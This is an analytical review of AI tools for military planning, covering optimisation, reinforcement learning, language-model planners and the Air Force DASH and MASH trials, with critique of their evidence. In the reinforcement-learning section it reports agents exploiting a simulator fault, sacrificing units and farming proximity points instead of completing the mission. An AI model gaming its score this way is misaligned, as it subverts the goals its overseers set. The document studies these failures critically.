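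Allocating forces seems closer to a standard optimisation problem, except when the program has to compare very different resources. Suppose a jamming aircraft is protecting one strike and a second strike needs it too. Lingel and colleagues describe a proposed marketplace in which "virtual liaisons" offer each unit's services at a price, so the price of moving the jammer would equal whatever the first strike stood to lose. Nobody had settled how to calculate the price, or in what units. Setting a price is especially difficult for a cyber tool that works only once, because the price should include every future use that the commander gives up.

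### Orders, monitoring and replanning

The older agendas are most out of date on writing orders. In 2020 Lingel and colleagues expected software trained on military chat rooms to write tasking messages and answer simple questions, but they thought extended conversation would be much harder. Language models can now hold extended conversations. An order still has to reach units on several networks, and someone has to check that it is complete. The omissions in MA-Bench suggest that fluent writing is weak evidence of completeness.

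Once an operation begins, the staff must judge whether it is achieving its objectives. Lingel and colleagues thought this assessment might be one of the jobs best suited to AI. Image recognition could inspect damage, and language software could read reports. The regional air operations centres had mostly assessed air operations, so they would first need a way to measure results in the other domains.

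Replanning repeats most of the earlier tasks under more time pressure. Software that finds new routes for aircraft was already well developed by 2020. For ground combat, *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) concludes that decision support during the fighting is feasible. Its program could finish a full analysis in time in some scenarios, but in others it might have to show the commander interim answers and update them as it found better ones. The paper leaves open whether reusing partial results could speed up the analysis when the situation changes, and how to group the options so that a commander can understand them.

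### The Air Force's 52 decisions

The Army's 2019 study noted that developers need a precise definition of each problem they are to solve. The US Air Force has since written such definitions. Its Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, developed in 2022, splits command and control into 52 decisions in four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the service has focused its experiments on battle management, which contains 13 of the decisions. Battle planning contains another 12, which the Air Force worked on with the Navy, according to a speaker in the Mitchell Institute's *AWS24 Fireside Chat Connecting and Empowering Weapon Systems Transcript* (2024).

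Each decision provides input to the next. Suppose a sensor picks up an unfamiliar radar. In the "perceive actionable entity" step, the battle manager decides whether it should become a target. The "match effectors" step selects the best available weapon. An Air Force solicitation on BidNet Direct defines the next step, "generate battle courses of action", as choosing the supporting actions and building a web of events that ends with every participant in a suitable place. For the radar, that might mean adding a jammer, a tanker and a runway for the return flight.

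Generating courses of action is therefore one step of 13, and the usefulness of a tool for it depends on the other 12. If software made all 13 decisions and got each right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors that nobody caught, it would get all of them right only about 51 per cent of the time (0.95^13).

The division makes the work easier to hand out. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the Air Force team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that companies can design a tool for one of these decisions within a week. The model also helps developers separate work that suits machines from decisions that need moral judgement, according to Brown in *Air Force plans to add 'science' to the 'art' of war*. The two can be hard to separate, because "perceive actionable entity" sounds technical but involves deciding that something is a target, one of the gravest choices in the sequence. Colonel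 Jonathan Zall, who devised the model, said he was not sure it had completely transformed the Air Force's modernisation effort yet.

### Why the data have to come first

All of these tools need data that they can find and open. RAND's *Developing a Concept of Operations for Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2021) argues that armed forces must first build an "information foundation" by tagging data, storing and moving them securely, and making them easy to reach, and that little progress is likely without it. It also predicts that AI will be able to forecast the status of aircraft before it can repeat its success at games in command, where information is incomplete, data are poor and an enemy interferes.

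Lingel and colleagues observed that a typical air operations centre ran more than 40 applications on between three and ten networks. The two most widely installed, a chat program and office software, had no connection to the rest. Classification also added work. A targeting team might combine SECRET coordinates with TOP SECRET background information, which put the whole product on the more restricted network. Officers directing the day's operations could not open it there, so somebody copied the coordinates across by hand. If each item carried its own classification tag, the SECRET network could retrieve the coordinates directly.

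The centres also failed to keep material that software could learn from. Staff deleted old files when their shared drives filled up, and Chainsaw, a popular application for planning tanker flights, did not save the data that passed through it. Lingel and colleagues recommended saving everything, including drafts and chat logs, but acknowledged that connecting so much data creates openings for cyberattacks.

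Language models weaken this argument a little, because they can read documents that nobody has formatted for a machine. The models still need access to those documents, and preparing the material seems to help. Breaking Defense reported that the developers of the best-performing tool in a 2025 Air Force experiment had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the written material beforehand. A headquarters at war would have to keep doing this as new reports arrived.

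### Where planning time goes

The second premise in the case for AI is that human staffs cannot replan fast enough. This is fairly convincing for a 72-hour air tasking cycle if "staffs" means the whole organisation, but it does not show that devising plans is what takes the time.

Lingel and colleagues note that coordination meetings fill much of the cycle and that plans must reach flying units more than ten hours before execution so that crews can prepare in detail. During one Pacific exercise, planners spent two hours before each commander's briefing making slides. Getting permission to use a particular cyber tool can take weeks, even after operators have gained access to the enemy's network.

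A hypothetical headquarters replans every six hours and spends 19 minutes drafting options, about as long as human teams took in an Air Force experiment. The six-hour interval is invented.

| Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Waiting for data and copying them between systems | 80 |
| Drafting options | 19 |
| Comparing options | 41 |
| Preparing slides | 60 |
| Meetings, legal review and approval | 120 |
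| Writing and sending orders | 40 |
| **Total** | **360** |

Software that drafts the options in one minute instead of 19 saves 18 minutes, or 5 per cent of the 360-minute cycle. In general, the share saved is *p*(1 − 1/*s*), where *p* is the task's share of the total time and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. Here *p* is 19/360 and *s* is 19. Even instant drafting would save only *p*, or 5.3 per cent.

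The headquarters would save more time, 156 minutes or 43 per cent, if software also compared the options, made the slides and handled the orders, taking one minute for each job. Almost all of the remaining 204 minutes would go on data, meetings and approvals. Halving the time for meetings and approvals would save 60 minutes without AI.

A battle manager chasing a mobile target may have little time, because modern air defence systems can typically switch on their radar, fire, pack up and start moving within five to 30 minutes. If 30 minutes are available, cutting drafting from 19 minutes to one increases the time left for everything else from 11 minutes to 29. Fast drafting is much more valuable when the target is mobile, provided the battle manager already has authority to act and the data have arrived.

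Some of the slower command work is also worth keeping because it exposes misunderstandings before anyone acts on them. In *"New" Challenges for Future C2*, Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe briefings in which subordinates repeat the mission and the commander's intent in their own words, then explain how they will carry out their part. The researchers link the lack of face-to-face briefings at Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003 to confusion that led an American aircraft to attack US Marines. They think that exploring options with software could build the same understanding faster, but they have not tested this.

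Other delays come from how the forces are organised. A planning program cannot give a theatre commander authority over the cyber or space units required for a plan. Schedules clash too, for instance when an air planning briefing coincides with a shift change at the cyber centre. Software could suggest another time, but both organisations would have to accept it. Regional headquarters also work differently from one another, so a change that helps in the Pacific could make things worse in the Middle East. For these reasons, Lingel and colleagues consider automating the tasking cycle probably necessary but not sufficient.

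So the second premise holds better for organisations than for the people who draft their plans. The Army gave no timings for its claim about the limits of human cognition, and RAND's public report does not break the 72 hours down by task. Until somebody measures how long each task takes in a real cycle, a buyer cannot tell whether a faster planning tool would save hours or minutes.

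## How AI systems generate and compare courses of action

The third premise in the case for AI is that software can produce sound plans faster than staffs can. Software is clearly faster, since programs now draft a course of action in seconds, but this saves time only if the plans are sound enough to use. Soundness is harder to judge, partly because a plan can meet three different standards.

### Feasible, valid and good plans

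A plan is feasible if the force can carry it out with the time, fuel, people and space it has. It is tactically valid if it also makes sense to a competent officer, because it serves the mission, takes risks in proportion to the gain and has units support one another. A good plan does better than the alternatives when the enemy reacts to it.

Suppose a supply convoy has to reach a forward airfield. Driving down the main road at noon is feasible, but no officer would approve it if enemy artillery can see the road. Going at night with an escort is valid, but it may still be a poor plan if the enemy expects it and a longer route through the hills would be safe.

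Military planners use a finer list of criteria, which *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) includes in its instructions to a language model. Each plan must be feasible, acceptable (worth its cost and risk), suitable (able to accomplish the mission) and distinguishable (significantly different from the other options). Three versions of the same attack could meet the first three criteria without giving the commander a real choice. Legality has to be judged separately. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, warns that optimising purely for casualties or captured ground may repeat the errors of past wars of attrition. Most of the experiments described below use scores based on roughly these measures.

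Software can calculate whether a plan is feasible. Checking whether it is valid takes expert judgement, or rules that capture some of that judgement. Finding out whether it is good requires testing it against an opponent, who has to be simulated before a war.

### Search and optimisation under constraints

The oldest method takes a list of options, a set of limits and a way to score plans, and returns the highest-scoring plan within the limits. Suppose a base's runway is damaged while four of its transport aircraft are in the air. Each aircraft can divert to one of three other bases, called Alder, Birch and Cedar, so there are 3^4, or 81, possible assignments. The table gives invented flying times and the fuel each aircraft has left beyond its safety reserve, all in minutes.

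| Aircraft | To Alder | To Birch | To Cedar | Fuel left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| 4 | 15 | 40 | 55 | 60 |

Aircraft 1 and 3 cannot reach Cedar, which leaves 36 possible assignments (2 × 3 × 2 × 3). Alder has parking for one aircraft, Birch for two and Cedar for two. Only nine of these assignments stay within those limits.

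With 20 aircraft there are 3^20 assignments, about 3.5 billion. A computer that checked a million a second would need 58 minutes. A well-designed program instead builds a plan one aircraft at a time and discards whole groups of plans at once. If one of the 20 cannot reach Cedar, the program can discard the nearly 1.2 billion assignments that send it there.

The program can also abandon a partial plan once it cannot beat the best plan found so far. Suppose the goal is to minimize total flying time, and the program has already found a plan that takes 115 minutes. It then tries sending aircraft 1 to Birch and aircraft 3 to Alder, which takes 65 minutes. Alder is now full, so the other two aircraft need at least 30 and 40 minutes, bringing the total to at least 135. The program therefore skips every plan that starts with these two assignments.

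The best of the nine remaining plans depends on the objective:

| Objective | Aircraft 1 | Aircraft 2 | Aircraft 3 | Aircraft 4 | Total flying time | Smallest fuel margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total flying time | Birch | Cedar | Birch | Alder | 115 | 5 |
| Largest margin for the aircraft closest to running out | Alder | Cedar | Birch | Birch | 125 | 15 |
| Least flying time with one space left free at Birch | Alder | Cedar | Birch | Cedar | 140 | 5 |

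A plan with ten more minutes of flying triples the smallest fuel margin. Keeping a space free at Birch, perhaps for a damaged aircraft that needs the repair hangar there, adds 25 minutes of flying. All three plans are feasible, and the commander has to judge which objective matters most tonight because the calculations don't determine that.

If the data are right, a program like this never returns an infeasible plan, and it can prove that no other plan scores higher. It fails when the real problem no longer matches the one it was given. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich et al., 2021) describes several earlier military systems with this weakness. In the late 1990s, the JFACC programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, explored ways to continuously re-optimise aircraft routes and activities. The Army's CADET turned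 a rough sketch of a battle into a detailed timetable. In the early 2000s, DARPA's RAID used game-solving algorithms to anticipate enemy plans. Such systems tended to work well once somebody had described the problem precisely, but adding a new weapon or tactic took long, expensive manual work.

In the diversion example, the program easily handles a crater at Birch by deleting Birch. Adding a tanker that can refuel the aircraft in flight is much harder, because the fuel limits then depend on where the tanker goes and which aircraft it refuels first. A programmer has to rebuild the model, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to cope with change.

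### Reinforcement learning in a simulator

With reinforcement learning, nobody has to write out the relationships between every unit and every limit. Designers supply a simulator, a list of permitted actions and a score. At each step the program, or agent, receives a description of the situation and picks an action. The simulator works out what happens and awards or deducts points. Over thousands of battles the agent adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to increase

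G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the points at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later points count for less. With γ at 0.99, ten points that arrive 100 steps from now are worth about 3.7 now. The output is a policy, which an officer cannot read like an order, so the officer has to watch what it does.

In a 2021 study sponsored by the US Army, Goecks and colleagues trained two "artificial commanders" this way. Both fought a fictional battle, Operation TigerClaw, in which an attacking force crosses a dry river valley and takes ground on the other side.

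One AI agent trained in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. The researchers redrew the map and turned the game's fantasy units into rough equivalents of tanks, infantry and artillery. The agent gained ten points for each unit that crossed the valley and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost ten for each retreat and each of its own units destroyed. It trained on 8,000 battles against the game's built-in opponent. Its scores in 100 test battles were slightly better than a human player's in ten, with fewer losses.

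The other agent trained in OpSim, a military planning simulator, and fought 212,000 battles in 44 hours on a high-performance computer. Over 100 test battles, it lost an average of 0.4 units, compared with about 4 for a commander that followed rules written by military experts. Average enemy losses rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The agent had learned to fight with its most lethal armoured units and keep the vulnerable ones out of the way.

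These are large gains over the rules, but the agents were tested in the same scenario they had trained on. They might have failed in a different valley, and the researchers say it is still unclear how varied the training should be. Training time is also a problem, because 44 hours is most of a 72-hour tasking cycle and a new situation may require more training.

Goecks and colleagues also describe the best-known failure of this method. In early experiments, an agent learned to exploit a simulator fault that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. Researchers often notice such tricks only when they examine an agent's behaviour after training. The agents also sacrificed units whenever this improved their score. A heavier penalty for losses can discourage this but is difficult to balance against the other goals.

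Even when the simulator has no faults, the scoring system can teach an agent the wrong behavior. Corbett's failed attempts to train agents to destroy an enemy squad may be an example. Killing the whole squad was worth up to 9.5 points, plus whatever the agent had collected on the way. The agent also received 0.002 points for every decision that brought its soldiers closer to the enemy, and an attempt could last 5,000 steps. If it made one decision per step, it could earn 10 points by moving closer without firing. The version with the highest average score earned 8.66 points per attempt and killed nobody. Corbett attributes the failure to training that settled too early on a mediocre solution, but given these point values, the agents may have learned exactly what the score rewarded.

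### Language models given doctrine and a mission

A language model can draft a plan from a written description, without a mathematical model of the problem or any training battles. Goecks and Waytowich tried this on the StarCraft II version of TigerClaw with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Their system, COA-GPT, gave the model:

- short excerpts from doctrine, such as the names of six forms of manoeuvre;
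- the mission, which was to cross by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective;
- the coordinates of four bridges;
- the type and position of all 16 friendly and 17 hostile units;
- two permitted commands, one to advance on a point and one to engage a particular enemy unit.

The model returned a named plan, a short rationale and one command for each friendly unit. A person could then ask for changes in ordinary language. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers always made the same two requests. The first was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to send only the scouts to one of the bridges and split the other ground units into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery. The game carried out the final commands without further guidance.

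The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. The plans that the model generated from text alone, without human suggestions, scored higher on average than those of earlier reinforcement-learning agents. The model generated plans in seconds, whereas one of those agents had needed 112,000 training battles. The best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert who played 15 games.

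Although that looks close to parity, COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods did, and the expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, while the expert and the learning agents could adjust throughout. The enemy also posed little challenge, since it defended fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol. The fifty simulations tested only five different plans per version, in a game with little randomness. The second human request settles a sizeable part of the plan, so the person who wrote it deserves some of the credit for the improved scores.

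The study shows that a language model can turn doctrine and a map into executable orders very quickly, but it is weak evidence that the orders are feasible for a real force. The instructions required the model to explain why its plan was feasible, and a model can write a convincing explanation without checking how much fuel the units have.

GPT-4 Turbo is also long out of date. The October 2026 tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues are a better guide to current models, although they cover only mission analysis. As well as leaving things out, each brief made three to five of the mistakes that the graders were looking for. When models listed the known facts, they made 44 per cent of the mistakes checked for in that task, such as reporting an unconfirmed claim as true. Giving five of the models more computing power for reasoning did not always raise their scores, and changed them by at most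 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief gets 1.

One of the briefs concerned a fictional crisis in Cuba, and the documents named seven partner governments in a table. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, cited that table three times but wrote "willing regional partners" instead of naming the governments. The phrase is accurate, but a planner would need the names to request landing rights.

### Systems that propose, check and repair

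Hybrid systems use a language model to propose plans and other software to test them. In the diversion example, an officer might type that Cedar's fuel truck has broken down, so no aircraft needed tomorrow should go there. The language model turns the sentence into a constraint, an optimiser finds the best assignment, and a rule checker confirms that the fuel and parking limits hold. McDowell and colleagues imagine planners working this way to set a minimum height over mountains or give one objective more weight. This approach would remove much of the manual rewriting that limited the older optimisers.

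It also creates a new way to fail. If the model marks the wrong aircraft as needed tomorrow, the optimiser will produce an optimal plan for the wrong problem, and that plan will still pass every check.

The most detailed measurements come from a Chinese system, which Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, tested on simulated bombing missions. It works in five stages:

1. One agent proposes routes that avoid the air defences.
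2. Another estimates each route's chance of success, likely losses and duration.
3. A planning agent turns the results into timed actions for bombers and escort fighters.
4. A rule checker looks for violations of the limits on resources, timing and the order of actions, and sends any errors back for repair.
5. A simulator runs the finished plan repeatedly against an enemy that reacts.

When a language model wrote the whole plan in one step, 72 per cent of the missions succeeded. With the full system, 86 per cent succeeded, and average losses fell from 2.28 aircraft to 1.33. Adding agents does not guarantee a better result. Without the route-finding agent, the success rate was 65 per cent, lower than when one model wrote the whole plan.

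In those trials the enemy followed a simple set of rules. Against a more capable simulated enemy, the full system's plans succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for plans from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 per cent for those from the Chinese model Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A buyer can therefore infer very little about the quality of a tool's plans from the fact that it uses a language model.

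Corbett proposes a different hybrid to make reinforcement learning workable. The agent would start from the plan that the unit's leader has already drawn up instead of from random movements. It could imitate that plan, or favour the plan's more successful moves while still trying to improve the score. This should shorten the search, but it has not yet been tested, and it might keep the software close to the leader's first idea.

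### Two architectures without results

Two other papers from 2026 describe complete planning systems but report no experiments. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, from South Korea, follows the steps of staff planning. A language model extracts the tasks and purpose from a higher headquarters' order. Another model fits the enemy's usual formation to the terrain, adds confirmed sightings, and estimates the positions of unseen units, which the map shows with dashed lines. Other software generates options, wargames them against the most likely enemy plan, and ranks them by chance of success, expected damage and reliability.

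According to the paper, current AI can generate all possible courses of action if it has the necessary data. This is hard to accept, because the 20 aircraft and three bases in the diversion example already give billions of combinations, even without accounting for timing or the enemy. The paper argues more convincingly that mission analysis needs the highest precision of any stage, because errors there lead to flawed plans. Current language models are unreliable at this stage. Testing plans against only the most likely enemy action is also risky, because a capable enemy has good reason to do something else.

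*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* describes a Brazilian design in which a coordinating agent divides a request among specialist agents, and a human must approve any action that affects weapons before it is taken. It proposes testing a future prototype by measuring how much sooner commanders receive options than they do now, and how closely the recommendations match plans written by experts. The comparison with experts would test validity, but it could not identify a plan better than theirs, because anything the experts had not thought of would count as a mistake.

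### What a simulator can certify

A simulator with accurate rules for movement and fuel can show that a plan is infeasible. It can also estimate how long a march will take and compare two plans under identical assumptions. Whether a plan wins in simulation depends heavily on how the simulator models the enemy.

*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) used 50 invented scenarios to test how a fixed plan performs when the opponent searches harder for a response. The plan won 92 per cent of the time against a single randomly generated response. When the opponent generated eight responses and used the one with the highest quality score, the win rate fell to 82 per cent. No language model took part, and both the scenarios and the scoring formulas were artificial, so these percentages should not be expected in a real headquarters. The direction of the effect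 is to be expected, however, because a plan that loses to one enemy response in ten will beat a random response 90 per cent of the time but always lose to an enemy who finds and uses that one.

Changing the modelled enemy can also change which plan looks best. Huang and colleagues ran seven plans against three versions of their enemy. One version could not predict the attackers' movements. Another had a standard prediction model, and the last had a model trained to concentrate on the most valuable aircraft. These are the success rates for three of the plans:

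| Plan | No prediction | Standard prediction | Prediction focused on valuable aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 90% | 53% |
| 3 | 84% | 50% | 53% |
| 7 | 78% | 80% | 73% |

Each of these plans was the best of the seven against one of the enemies. Plan 1 did much better against an enemy using the standard prediction model than against one that made no predictions, possibly because decoys made the model's predictions less accurate. A cautious commander would choose plan 7, because its worst result is far better than the worst results of the others. Some of the percentages could have come from only 10 or 15 simulated battles, so small differences in the table mean little, but a fall from 84 per cent to around 50 is hard to attribute to chance.

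Searching through many plans adds another problem, because the plan with the highest score is often one that got lucky. Suppose 100 plans all have a true success rate of 60 per cent, and a program simulates each of them ten times. There is a 99 per cent chance that at least one plan will succeed nine times or more, and the program will recommend it as a 90 per cent plan. Running more simulations would reduce the effect of luck, but it would not correct an error in the simulator. If the simulator treats an impassable ravine as passable, a plan that sends tanks across it will keep succeeding however many times it is run. The more plans a program searches, the more likely it is to find one that benefits from such an error, so its best plan should be checked more closely than an average one.

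Simulators also omit parts of real combat. Corbett's simulated squad cannot send a few soldiers ahead to scout, and Huang and colleagues' simulated aircraft fight in only two dimensions. TigerClaw combines ground forces with some aviation, but none of these simulations include ships, satellites or cyber operations, the parts of a multi-domain plan that human staffs find hardest to combine.

The third premise is therefore well supported for feasible plans, provided that someone has written down the limits and separate software checks the plans against them. For tactically valid plans, the support is moderate and comes from narrow tests. There is no good evidence yet that AI can quickly produce plans that would work well against a real enemy across several domains.

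Experienced planners can check a simulator's rankings without relying on its assumptions. Huang and colleagues asked human experts to rank seven plans and compared their order with the simulator's. The two orders were identical, except that the experts put the simulator's second choice first. A language model that ranked the plans from their text put the same plan first as the simulator but misplaced four of the others. It ranked one plan fourth that the experts and the simulator both ranked sixth. In the simulation, the enemy predicted that plan's route and inflicted severe losses.

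## What the Air Force's experiments with battle managers found

The US Air Force has compared planning software with working battle managers, whereas most of the tests described so far compared it with other software or with one person playing a strategy game. In the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, companies spend about two weeks at an unclassified site in Las Vegas building software for one of the 13 battle-management decisions. Battle managers criticise the software while the companies build it, and then crews use it in a simulated battle.

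The series began in April 2025. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) dates it to 2024, probably because the Air Force's wider campaign of AI experiments started that year. In September 2024 the same organisers had also held a five-day forerunner with eight companies, which *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* (Henley) describes without using the name DASH. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the team, said the results "certainly exceeded human ability" but admitted that the data were not ready for final claims. His team also looked at completeness, or whether the software had considered every asset that could sensibly do the job. The Air Force's public accounts of the later trials give no figures for completeness.

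### DASH 1: deciding what can be done

The April 2025 trial focused on working out which actions towards a given unit, such as a strike, a rescue or a delivery of supplies, are possible, permissible and desirable. Four companies and a team of military programmers took part, along with American and Canadian battle managers. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the crews first fought a scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software.

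With the software, the crews' average decision time fell to a seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid answers, with about the same error rate. It therefore produced less than one and a half times as many valid answers for each problem it responded to, so most of the gain came from responding to more problems.

The weakness of this design is that the crews had already practised on one scenario when they got the software. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* also describes this order of runs. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but it could account for part of the improvement. Starting half the crews with the software would have shown how much practice contributed.

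### DASH 2: choosing a weapon

In July 2025, six companies and a military team built tools for the "match effectors" decision. The simulated battle included Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. According to DefenseScoop's on-site report, *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the tools gave battle managers a ranked list of options, often with reasons.

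The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

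That last result is a projection, since the adjusted program did not compete. The result also means that more than two-thirds of that program's errors had the same cause. A factor missing from the algorithm may be missing from every option it generates, so three hundred options from such a program are much less varied than they look.

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer working with the organisers, gave a more cautious account than the official announcement. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but not all of the software's plans would work. The errors were subtle. In an example he gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software picked a weapon with an infrared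 sensor without accounting for cloud cover. Claude thought people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. He said two weeks was too short to build in all the necessary checks, and he expected later versions to do better.

His account may be consistent with the claim of equal accuracy, because people also propose plans that would fail. But if the error rates are equal, 30 times as many options will include 30 times as many wrong ones, which someone has to find.

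In the cloud error, the software left out an important fact, so this was not a hallucination in the usual sense, in which a language model makes something up. The distinction matters for the next trial, where the organisers reported seeing no hallucinations.

### DASH 3: generating a course of action

The third trial took place in September 2025, judging by the date on an official photograph, although SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* puts it in December. Six companies and a military team built tools to generate complete courses of action, and American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kind of problem. Some problems were routine for an air force, such as planning a strike or rerouting aircraft after damage to their base. Less routine problems included protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship and investigating an unusual electromagnetic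 signal.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the results that supporters of AI planning now cite most often. People took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met that standard.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, described the software as "up to 90% faster", but his own figures imply that it cut the time by about 95 per cent, from 19 minutes to one. The Air Force has not explained the difference, which may come from averaging over several tools or problems.

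The trial only partly tested whether developers had fixed errors like the one with the clouds, because the simulation could not fully represent weather. Staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, had been sceptical beforehand, but the trial increased her trust in the tools. She thought that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

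### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the tasks from the 2025 trials in a single trial, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). One program recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the means of doing it, and a third added supporting aircraft, jammers and other help. In each simulation, software from the Air Force Research Laboratory connected programs from different teams. Six companies and a military team took part, and Space Force personnel joined the crews for the first time.

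The connection worked, which is useful because the Air Force wants to be able to replace one company's program without rebuilding the rest. There is little evidence on performance. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could now do five or six in that time with the tool, though the team had also had a week of practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled those of the previous trials. Neither account reports how many of the plans were valid.

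This figure would be the most useful one to have, because errors build up along a chain of decisions unless people check the intermediate results or a later program rejects an earlier program's bad choice.

Another DASH trial followed in July 2026, and the Air Force announced it in September. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) reports that a Space Force officer led the crew and that the teams built tools to recommend actions on targets and generate courses of action. The organisers changed the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may shoot, during the simulation. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the laboratory says it measured runs with and without the companies' software in real time, but the article gives no results for speed or validity. DASH 3 therefore remains the only trial in the series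 with published validity figures for both people and software.

### Seven times faster, or 400 times?

The published speed figures differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

| Trial and source | Without the software | With the software | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, Cannon | Crew's decision time | Same crew using the software | 7 |
| DASH 2, Ohlund | Making recommendations | Software's recommendations | 16 |
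| DASH 2, Claude, per batch | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds | 120 |
| DASH 2, Claude, per plan | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 400 |
| DASH 3, Ohlund | 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | More than 19 |
| MASH, Sochia | 1 tasking in 50–60 minutes | 5 or 6 taskings in the same time | 5–6 |

The 400-fold figure is arithmetically correct, but a commander who needs one good plan gains little from the other nine. The two lowest figures, from DASH 1 and MASH, are for crews using the software, while the others time only the software as it generates options. Crews probably gain less because they still have to read the options and choose one. The tasks also differed, and one of the two figures is a single captain's estimate, so this is only a rough pattern. Even so, five to seven times faster is a better guess than 400 times at what a headquarters might gain on these tasks.

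### What the 97 and 48 per cent compare

DASH 3 is better evidence than the computer-game experiments for the third premise, that software can produce sound plans faster than staffs can, because its participants do this work for a living and the problems crossed several domains. It strongly supports the claim that software is faster. It supports the claim that the plans are sound less strongly, because several features of the trial probably lowered the human score or raised the software's.

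The human planners faced problems outside their training. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately given operators unfamiliar multi-domain problems and an hour to solve them. Most had experience only in air operations. One enlisted participant had two years of training and no experience with electronic warfare. A battle manager at DASH 2 had told DefenseScoop that he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft when a satellite might do the job with less risk. A staff with its own space, cyber and naval specialists may therefore score much higher than the planners' 48 per cent.

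The data were also unfamiliar to the battle managers, who normally use classified networks with real figures for weapons and sensors. The trial used unclassified approximations so that companies could take part. Experienced operators' knowledge may have been useless, or even misleading if the approximations differed from the real figures.

Ohlund replies that the software faced the same handicaps. Both sides got the same briefing material, about 20 pages that ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, but he said, "The computer does not forget." This is a fair answer to the charge that the trial was rigged. Remembering a mass of new data is also part of the job in war, when weapons and units change. But his answer suggests that some of the human errors were failures of memory, and a searchable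 table might prevent many of those without any AI planning.

The same problem affects the preparation of the data. The best tool's developers reformatted the data beforehand, but the published accounts do not give the time this took or mention any comparable help for the human planners. If the reformatting took a day, the software's one-minute answers depended on a day of human work, though this objection largely disappears if most of that work can be automated.

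The organisers also put the operators under stress so that they would not sit and wait for a problem to solve. That seems reasonable, since battle managers are under stress in war. The software should also be tested under wartime conditions, including missing messages and false reports, but the published descriptions of DASH 3 mention no such test.

The battle managers' lack of training matters less when asking whether this software could help them with unfamiliar problems, because that lack is why they might need it. DASH 3 is encouraging on that question, but it gives little guidance on whether software plans better than a well-prepared multi-domain staff. The trial also measured only whether plans were viable and valid, and did not test how they would do against an enemy who reacted to them.

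### The best of six tools

The 97 per cent is the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent appears to be for the human planners as a group. The Air Force has not published scores for the other tools or for the best human crew. Picking the highest score after the event makes a tool look better than it is, even if the judges grade every plan correctly. Picking the highest-scoring plan from many simulated ones has the same effect.

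If six tools all had a true validity of 80 per cent and judges scored 30 plans from each, the standard deviation of each score would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7.3 percentage points. The highest of six such scores is on average about 1.27 standard deviations above the true value, so the top-scoring tool would score about 89 per cent by chance. If the judges tested that tool again on new problems, they should expect a score of about 80 per cent.

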